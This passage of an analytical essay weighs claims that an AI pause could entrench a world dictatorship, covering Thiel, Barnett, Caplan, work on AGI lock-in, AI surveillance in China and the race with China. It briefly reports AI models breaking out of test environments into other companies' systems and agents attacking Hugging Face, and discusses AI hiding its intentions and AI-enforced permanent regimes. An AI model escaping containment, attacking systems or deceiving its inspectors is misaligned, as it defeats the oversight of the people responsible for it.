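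Thiel objects to the one-world state mainly because no rival would check it and nobody could leave it, whereas people could at least try to leave East Germany. He doubts that local government would soften its rule, because a danger that threatens everyone gives the world government a reason to make the decisions itself. To stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". It might still fail to prevent a catastrophe, which people would then suffer after already living under tyranny.

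Thiel also counts stagnation among the dangers of pursuing safety. When an economy grows, one group can gain without taking from another. If fear of technology stops growth, he expects politics to become a nasty struggle over a fixed amount of wealth, and then more autocratic. He grants that the technologies are dangerous but thinks a society without growth is more dangerous. In a 2025 lecture that Jay Michaelson quotes in Arc Magazine, he said that existential risk "pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it".

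That lecture was one of four private lectures Thiel gave in San Francisco in September and October 2025. In the first, according to recordings cited by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but in this one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He also said that parts of the system already exist in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. He thought America was both the most likely place for a one-world state to begin and the most likely source of resistance to it.

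Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the argument that November in *Voyages to the End of the World*, in First Things. They retell *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers and frightens the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government. They write that philosophy can give only one answer to the question "One world or none?" They rephrase it as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", to which they say a Christian can answer "Neither" and hope for new technologies and a narrow third way. Thiel has said little about what that third way is. In the Hoover conversation he suggested that sceptics of globalisation should negotiate any treaties, because they will read the details.

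Their next essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a portrait of a technocrat who builds regulatory regimes, but the essay mentions AI only once, in a list of things young people fear, and doesn't discuss regulating it. Thiel addressed AI regulation directly at a conference in Aspen that month. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he argued that Pope Leo XIV's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States and help China, so he holds both of the main fears about coordination.

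### The argument without the theology

Thiel uses scripture to make an ordinary political claim, which one can accept or reject without having an opinion on the Book of Revelation. He argues that people who believe everything is at stake will accept almost any power that promises to save them, and won't look closely at its terms. A world authority that gained power this way would be under little pressure to give it up.

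The theology also has critics. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) calls the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon unbiblical, because in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and is destroyed by it. Michaelson disputes Thiel's reading of Thessalonians. The verse, which doesn't mention the Antichrist, describes people who feel safe just before sudden destruction, so someone who warns about AI could quote it against Thiel.

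These objections don't address the political claim, but the theology also harms political debate. Lichtenberg points out that if people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular regulation in good faith. The historian Robert Fuller, quoted in The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*, says that talk of a satanic enemy creates a crisis mentality that justifies even immoral acts. Fear of world government can produce emergency powers in this way too, which is very close to the process Thiel warns about. Reason quotes him speaking warmly of an older anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

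The late 1940s, an example Thiel chose himself, are the best test so far of the political claim. Fear of the bomb was as strong as his argument requires, and physicists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer said publicly that lasting peace required world government, but none followed. The fear did enlarge national power, especially in the United States, where Congress made whole areas of physics secret and the president gained sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Frightened people seem to turn to the state they already have, so a panic over AI would probably strengthen the American and Chinese governments first, and lead to a world authority only if the two agreed to create one.

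Thiel also argues that we should worry more about the one-world state because hardly anyone does. That was a fair point in 2024, but it is weaker now that an American president tells other leaders he opposes global regulation of AI.

Thiel's claim about stagnation has mixed support. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies from 1870 to 2014. It found that far-right parties raised their vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, while ordinary recessions had no similar effect. So economic trouble can feed extremism, but slow growth alone may not. It also matters how much a limit on AI would reduce growth. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, Thiel guessed that AI was roughly as big as the internet was in the late 1990s. If he is right, a pause would not reduce growth very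 much, but it is not very necessary either. Someone who expects superintelligence will think a pause would give up far more growth and avoid far more danger.

### Matthew Barnett's indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) makes a secular case that a pause on AI could last indefinitely. Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) was then a researcher at Epoch AI and later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, and advanced AI as AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

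He describes three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could adopt a short pause and keep extending it. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. This is roughly how he explains American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

A short pause might be extended because nobody knows how to show that it is safe to end it. Many advocates worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close inspection. Barnett doubts that developers, if required to prove this isn't happening, could do so in six months, or perhaps even in decades. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, could meanwhile come to support the pause for their own reasons. The longer it lasts, the more unused chips and ideas accumulate, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI ability,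 which gives officials who foresee the jump another reason to wait.

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans.

| Moratorium | What followed |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), 1974 | Scientists resumed within about two years, under safety guidelines |
| Gain-of-function research (making germs more dangerous in order to study them), 2014 | The US government lifted its funding pause in 2017, then imposed a new one in 2025 |
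| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a treaty banned such tests in 1963 |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | National bans, many still in force |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month halt for older reactors became part of a full phase-out, which ended in 2023 |

None of the lasting bans produced a tyranny. The test-ban treaty created no world police, and France and China, which refused to sign it, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and an ordinary Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Germany was still a democracy when it closed its last reactors. A permanent prohibition differs from a permanent emergency because it forbids citizens to do something in particular rather than letting officials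 do whatever they judge necessary.

Barnett can answer that the bans on human cloning and open-air nuclear tests were easy to keep because no country could get rich by breaking them. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive years of international pressure because a small country gains so much by becoming one. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Since the cost of training also keeps falling, he concludes that only a global police state could plausibly maintain a ban for more than a few decades, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. He fears that the distrust created by such a state would outlast the ban, as differences in political culture between eastern and western Germany have outlasted the Berlin Wall.

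Readers of the essay disputed this last step. One replied that people and states would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so pausing would raise that risk only slightly. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that Germany, the Soviet Union and China had all been totalitarian within the last century. These examples show that totalitarianism is common enough to worry about, but they were national regimes, and none arose to enforce a ban on a technology. Barnett himself says that the need for a world government can be seen either as a terrible consequence of a long pause or as a reason the pause would fail. If it fails, its opponents should worry less about dictatorship and more about a sudden, disorderly restart.

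Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen. But in 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract, and he noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality well. Models have since broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, so the evidence is no longer only abstract, though none of those incidents came near a catastrophe. Barnett ends with the example of Bertrand Russell, a philosopher once famous for his pacifism, who argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind, and the nuclear war he thought inevitable has not happened.

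### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

*Reason* likens Thiel's warning to the argument of *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a book by the economic historian Robert Higgs that Thiel does not cite. Higgs studied how the American government grew between the 1890s and the 1980s and found a ratchet effect. The government expanded sharply in a crisis and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis.

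US federal spending around the First World War shows how an emergency increase can partly outlast the emergency. Spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell by more than four-fifths, to around $2.9 billion in the mid-1920s. Adjusted for inflation, that was still about two and a half times the prewar level, though a good part of it went to war debt and veterans.

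Higgs cared more about legal powers and public attitudes than about budgets. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act, and later presidents used the same law for the embargo on Cuba. Higgs thought that crises also taught Americans to accept what they would once have refused. His evidence is historical, with no control group, and it includes a counterexample. During the severe depression of the 1890s, the federal government took few new powers because most leaders still believed that it shouldn't, which suggests that whether a crisis enlarges government depends on what people already think government is for.

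*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase. If the yearly chance of decline were normally 4%, hypothetically, it would rise to 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. The finding also doesn't prove that emergencies cause decline. A leader who already means to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and the war or unrest behind the declaration also does damage.

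About nine in ten constitutions provide for emergencies. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared natural disasters across countries and found that, after accounting for severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had not expected this, and their preferred explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power instead of concentrating on relief.

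COVID-19 was the nearest thing to a worldwide test of emergency powers, since almost every government took them within a few weeks. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, tracked 144 countries for seven kinds of violation, including emergency measures with no time limit, limits on the legislature and abusive enforcement. Its *Democracy Report 2021* found major violations in 9 democracies, moderate ones in 23, and one or the other in 55 autocracies. Most democracies behaved acceptably, and V-Dem judged that the direct effect on levels of democracy in 2020 was limited.

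V-Dem's yearly reports counted 25 countries moving towards autocracy in 2020, 33 in 2021 and 42 in 2022. But the trend began well before the pandemic, and these counts don't isolate its effects. Individual countries are more informative. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. The government gave up that power in June but declared a new emergency in November. In May 2022, when the pandemic no longer justified an emergency, it kept its powers by declaring another one based on the war in Ukraine.

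### Why an end date may not be enough

The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which makes a power expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses work best when someone independent must approve the renewal. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they activated about 470 special legal provisions. In response, Congress passed a law that ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

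When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it gave sixteen surveillance provisions an end date. It made fourteen permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020. The worst precedent is Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. It was due to expire after four years, but a parliament of Hitler's own supporters renewed it. South Africa's present constitution has a better design. An emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60% of the members.

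This safeguard suits AI poorly. The public can see when a war ends or an epidemic recedes, but the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI doesn't go away, so an authority could sincerely say every year that the danger remained. The thirty-day limit in MIRI's draft treaty covers only emergency changes, not the controls themselves. If the controls had a fixed end date, every company and rival government would also know when to have its chips ready. Negotiators could instead specify in advance what evidence would end a pause, such as a method of detecting deception that outside researchers had failed to defeat. The public could then hold the authority to that standard, though this wouldn't help if nobody ever found such a method.

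### Thiel's interests

Thiel's critics often reply by pointing to his investments. He has backed many AI companies, and Palantir sells surveillance and data analysis to governments. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", while granting the theology may well be sincere. The New Republic argues that Thiel's description of the Antichrist, with its obsession with apocalypse, control and surveillance, fits Thiel himself.

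This is a good reason to check what Thiel says, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and people on the other side have commercial interests too. The evidence from Higgs, Lührmann and Rooney is about whether governments keep emergency powers after emergencies end, and it doesn't depend on what Thiel owns. Bostrom, whom Thiel casts as a servant of the Antichrist, gave a similar warning about surveillance systems built for emergencies.

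Thiel talks at length about treaties, regulators and activists, but much less about the companies that would supply the monitoring. An authority that wanted to watch every keystroke would have to buy the tools from somebody, and Palantir, in which Thiel has invested, would be an obvious bidder. The suppliers would then have a commercial reason to want the emergency renewed.

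## Why a world dictatorship might never end

Governments that cling to emergency powers usually lose them eventually, because they lose an election or a war, or because their leader dies. Germany, Russia and China all recovered to some degree after Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Critics of global coordination fear a world government that no election, war or leader's death could remove. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts such a regime in the same category as human extinction, since both would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, draws on Ord's argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

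*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, still ranks the danger somewhat below the most urgent ones. A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and both steps seem unlikely. Researchers have studied the second step more closely.

### What ended earlier totalitarian regimes

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian regimes had been so short-lived. If they fell because of some inherent weakness, the world can expect to outlast the next one, but if they were just unlucky or careless, a future one might not fall.

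Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler could have ruled for life, since he sees no serious internal opposition to Hitler, and the generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their regimes softened because different people took over. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Deng Xiaoping gave Chinese farming back to private hands in all but name. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms in the 1980s got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

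Economic failure explains little about why totalitarianism ended. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith mainly because freer countries existed nearby. Future leaders came from the senior officials, who were the most likely to travel and could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can avoid this exposure by shutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it also misses foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

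A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. No foreign army could defeat it, its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, though one of them might liberalise and make the others look bad.

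North Korea fits this theory poorly. It has existed since 1948 beside a South Korea that is now far richer, it has twice passed power from father to son, and its nuclear weapons deter the conquest that Caplan expected to end such states in the long run. Totalitarian rule can apparently survive both succession and free neighbours for a long time. That makes a permanent dictatorship more plausible, but it also suggests that the absence of free neighbours matters less than Caplan thought. A world state would also have weaknesses. Its officials could read about freer times unless it falsified history as thoroughly as Orwell's Party did, and its provinces could break away, as the Soviet republics did.

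### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted this involved guesswork, but thought explicit numbers would make disagreements clearer.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None, given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
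| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers imply that Caplan put the chance of a single world state at no more than about one in five, because a higher chance would by itself push the total above 5%.

The 25% could include cases in which tyranny came before world government, because a dictator who conquered the world would also reduce the number of countries to one. The jump from 0.1% to 25% therefore doesn't mean that founding a world government would make lasting tyranny 250 times more likely. Caplan partly answers this objection by saying he expects major moves towards world government to happen democratically or not at all. He doubts that any country could keep a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to itself for long enough to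 subjugate the others. Someone who expects AI to improve itself quickly has less reason to share that doubt.

Bostrom, who edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's arrangement does. Caplan replied that a democratic world government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and that no free country would then remain outside it as a safety valve.

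In Caplan's example of how it might begin, governments tire of negotiating one environmental treaty at a time, create a global environmental agency and press the remaining countries to join. Since environmental rules affect most of the economy, the agency ends up running much of its members' domestic policy. More generally, Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. Advocates of a halt to AI fit that description, but they can point out that he also considers a small probability of totalitarianism the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action.

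Caplan also thought that better surveillance was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but it could not recognise a doubter in the party who kept quiet until he reached the top. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could expose such people, drugs or genetic selection that could make a population docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He did not discuss replacing officials with machines.

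### How AI could preserve a regime

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which is less than superintelligence. It discusses whether such an institution is feasible and says little about whether anyone would build one. The methods it describes could protect a democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but a tyrant could also use them.

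A tyrant would first need to preserve his wishes. Written instructions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A regime with AGI could store an AI that had learned the tyrant's views in detail, or perhaps a digital copy of his brain, and consult it when something unexpected came up. Keeping several copies would protect the data from decay. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This assumes the errors are independent, so the regime would have to keep the copies far enough apart that one fire or earthquake could not destroy them all.

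A permanent dictatorship would also need subordinates who carried out the ruler's wishes. Every past dictator has depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire and officials who might plot against him. AI systems could do both jobs, and they would not grow old. Ending ageing in human rulers might do much less to prolong a dictatorship. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that it would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Replacing disloyal subordinates with AI systems would deal with coups as well as deaths.

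This step assumes that someone solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem than today's companies do. The regime would need AI of only roughly human ability, and that AI could be slow and expensive because the regime could forbid competitors. If alignment fails altogether, they expect AI systems to end up ruling instead of people.

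Even loyal AI systems might change as they learn. The regime could regularly reset them to a tested version, have others supervise each one, and have several fresh copies vote on difficult decisions. Voting removes random errors but not flaws that all the copies share. In the extreme case, the regime could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress to keep its AI from encountering ideas that might change it. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure of this part of the argument. They think it more likely than not that a regime could eliminate drift in its AI systems, but they cannot rule out every source of it.

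Finally, the regime would have to stop everyone else from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the cost of having one human-level AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the processing power of a human brain, rented for $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the slow rate, the annual cost would be about $117 trillion, still roughly as much as the world produces. At the fast rate, it would be $2.3 trillion, which a world government could afford.

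A dominant regime may not need such close surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues think it could leave most people alone if it kept them from building very destructive weapons or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. They give at least a 20% chance that one could last a trillion years, with alien civilisations the most likely interruption. But these estimates depend on many assumptions. The argument that a regime could outlast all opposition assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create and arm it. The argument therefore supports only the last step towards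 world dictatorship, when the tyranny can no longer be undone, and doesn't establish how likely the earlier steps are.

The regime could take power before it had all this technology. If it were stable enough to last a few decades, it could use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries. There might be no single moment when opponents could see that it was about to become permanent.

### An older dispute over world government

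In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states to a single power that had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He recommended a voluntary league of free states instead, although he thought reason alone pointed towards a world republic.

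Kant expected a world despotism to be terrible but temporary. It would fail partly because a ruler's orders have to pass through thousands of distant officials, who misunderstand them or have plans of their own. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to reduce this problem, since a regime could copy one trusted administrator into every office. AI might therefore remove one reason Kant expected despotism to collapse.

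The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that a world government could come into being. In "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1949), he attacked the idea, popular after Hiroshima, that frightened nations could create one by agreeing on a constitution. He argued that governments have only a limited power to create a community. They rest on existing loyalties and habits, and a police force cannot hold together people who share none. Fear of a common enemy had often united peoples, but he knew of no case in which fear of each other had been enough.

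Niebuhr's argument explains well why the campaign for world government failed in the 1940s, but AI could weaken it in two ways. An AI system that attacked everyone would be a common enemy, which the atomic bomb never was. And a government that can use AI to make loyal soldiers and police has less need for a community that supports it, so his argument is reassuring only as long as governments need large numbers of people to enforce their orders.

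In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an alternative to both unrestrained states and a world ruler. In this arrangement, which he calls negarchy, the members restrain one another and the centre so that nobody can dominate. His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up the freedom to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the federal government had a small army and divided powers. Deudney thinks that nuclear weapons have made a system of independent states too dangerous, and that a union of mutual restraints could control these weapons without a world ruler.

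His example shows that a union need not turn into a despotism, at least for the citizens it counted as members. The early United States lasted more than seventy years on these terms, but it held millions of people in slavery and broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000. The states could also resist the central government because they had their own soldiers. A global union would need some equivalent, and it is hard to see what that would be if only one side had advanced AI.

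### What AI has done for dictators so far

The most careful evidence on AI and repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 and matched them with a database of almost three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had awarded about 28,000 of those contracts to facial-recognition companies.

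Unrest made local governments buy more of this technology in the following quarter, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. To get around this, the researchers used a statistical method to pick out, from 18 weather measurements, the conditions that made protests more likely when there was already unrest elsewhere in the country. Then they checked whether such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already acquired more AI than elsewhere.

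One standard deviation more police AI, a fairly large difference between places, reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. When police had also bought more cameras, the AI reduced the effect by about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services.

The study is persuasive evidence that facial recognition prevents some protests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the standard errors imply that the effect of AI without the extra cameras could be anywhere from almost zero to about half. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

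The study also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software products within two years, including products for commercial customers. An autocracy can therefore help its economy by paying for better tools of control, which makes it less likely to fall behind its neighbours as Caplan's isolated regimes do.

Newer work is more sceptical. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising while surveillance has grown. The rise is compatible with the weather study, because AI can prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause more. But it suggests that surveillance is far from giving the Chinese government total control.

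In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that the difficulty of using AI to identify a regime's enemies is partly mathematical. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime, and a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people. In a population of one million, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. The police can ignore these alerts, which makes the system useless, or pursue them and create new enemies.

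The conclusion that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic seems too strong. A second test that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would keep 98 of the real threats and leave only about 100 innocent suspects. Such a test may be hard to find, but cheap AI investigators would make it much easier to follow up thousands of leads. A sufficiently brutal regime also may not care whether it arrests innocent people. Stalin's police arrested enormous numbers of them, and he stayed in power until he died.

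Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing about the people who run these systems. Citizens learn to avoid whatever the software looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Such abuse added to the anger behind the nationwide demonstrations that November, after which Beijing abandoned most of its COVID restrictions. An AI official with no career to protect might not falsify its reports, but no government has one yet.

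Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A permanent dictatorship would have to automate the work of the people who were willing to shoot, and we can learn little about that from studies of facial recognition.

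For the next few years, AI may make the most difference in countries that are not yet full dictatorships. China built its surveillance on an older network of neighbourhood committees and local police. Carrozza and colleagues worry that governments without such a network can now buy a ready-made system. At least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled city surveillance, according to a March 2026 study reported in African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, though this spending does not prove that the systems work.

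### Whether a ban would forbid the tyrant's tools

A ban on advanced AI would forbid most of the AI that could make a tyranny permanent. This is a problem for people who oppose the ban because they fear permanent tyranny.

This reply works well if the ban also binds the armies and security services of the states that enforce it. Nobody could then build the AGI that the lock-in argument requires. A world dictator would still grow old and depend on officials who might betray him and soldiers who might disobey. He would also face Kant's problem of governing at a distance.

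But a ban is a weaker answer to Caplan, whose argument does not depend on AI. He thinks a totalitarian world state would be unusually stable because it would have no rivals. If enforcing the ban required a world government, as Hanson believes, the ban would stop AI from making a dictatorship permanent but would create a state without rivals. If a treaty between separate states were enough, those states could go on competing and criticising each other, and most of Caplan's worry would not apply.

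The reply fails if the enforcer keeps advanced AI for itself, even for a respectable reason such as detecting secret projects or doing safety research. A single authority with the best AI and the right to destroy everyone else's is very close to the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. They mention that such an institution might forbid superior AI to protect the less capable systems it trusted. Outsiders might find it hard to distinguish such a ban from a safety rule. A critic who fears tyranny should therefore worry less about the limits in MIRI's draft treaty than about its exceptions and its possibly lighter inspection of military and intelligence sites.

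The reply also fails if existing AI is already enough to make a dictatorship permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas could plausibly make a regime extremely stable, as could the right combination of other technologies. MIRI's draft would leave today's models running, and a secret police could use them to read every official's messages. That might help it find the hidden doubters who worried Caplan. There is no evidence yet that this would make a regime permanent, and the regime would still need human soldiers. But a later ban would leave it with more capable systems.

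A world authority created to enforce a ban on AI could turn tyrannical decades later and lift the ban for its own use, with no rival left to object. It would first have to rebuild the industry that the ban had dismantled, which would give its opponents some warning and perhaps a chance to stop it. Without a ban, the same AI tools might arrive much sooner, and a small group that controlled them could seize power before any world government existed.

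## How slowing down could put a rival nation in charge

The warning that an AI pause would let China rule the world combines three claims:

- If the United States paused alone, China would take the lead.
- The country that leads in AI will hold power over the others.
- Chinese rule would be a catastrophe.

Politicians often make all three claims at once. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). But the claims depend on very different evidence. Someone can expect China to overtake because of its chip numbers yet doubt that better models would let it command anyone, or dread Chinese rule while thinking it very unlikely. Bessent's position is also more flexible than that quote suggests. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary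 Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that in October he criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable.

### Aschenbrenner's case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

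His example of what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and tank sights, and it destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI produces ten years of progress in military technology every year, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's.

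Aschenbrenner doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the side that was behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile left.

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good, so each would be tempted to break out of the treaty. He hopes instead that an alliance of democracies will build a healthy lead and use part of it to slow down at dangerous moments, perhaps for six months. He thinks an alliance two years ahead could do this safely, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly race on regardless.

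### Amodei's position from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started from a similar view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing.

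A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed surprisingly cheap, and many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they had misunderstood the field, because the cost of AI had been falling all along. In January 2026 he wrote another long essay. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* summarised it as arguing that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He still called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going.

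In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he wanted to slow AI development by September. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous AI from the models they had. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

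Amodei's view of China changed much less. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their companies' lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, he fears, those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If they survived, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

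Amodei also wants the American lead to grow. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asks Washington to keep China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them. He also wants tougher action against smugglers and against Chinese developers who use chips in foreign data centres remotely. He expects these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most to geopolitics.

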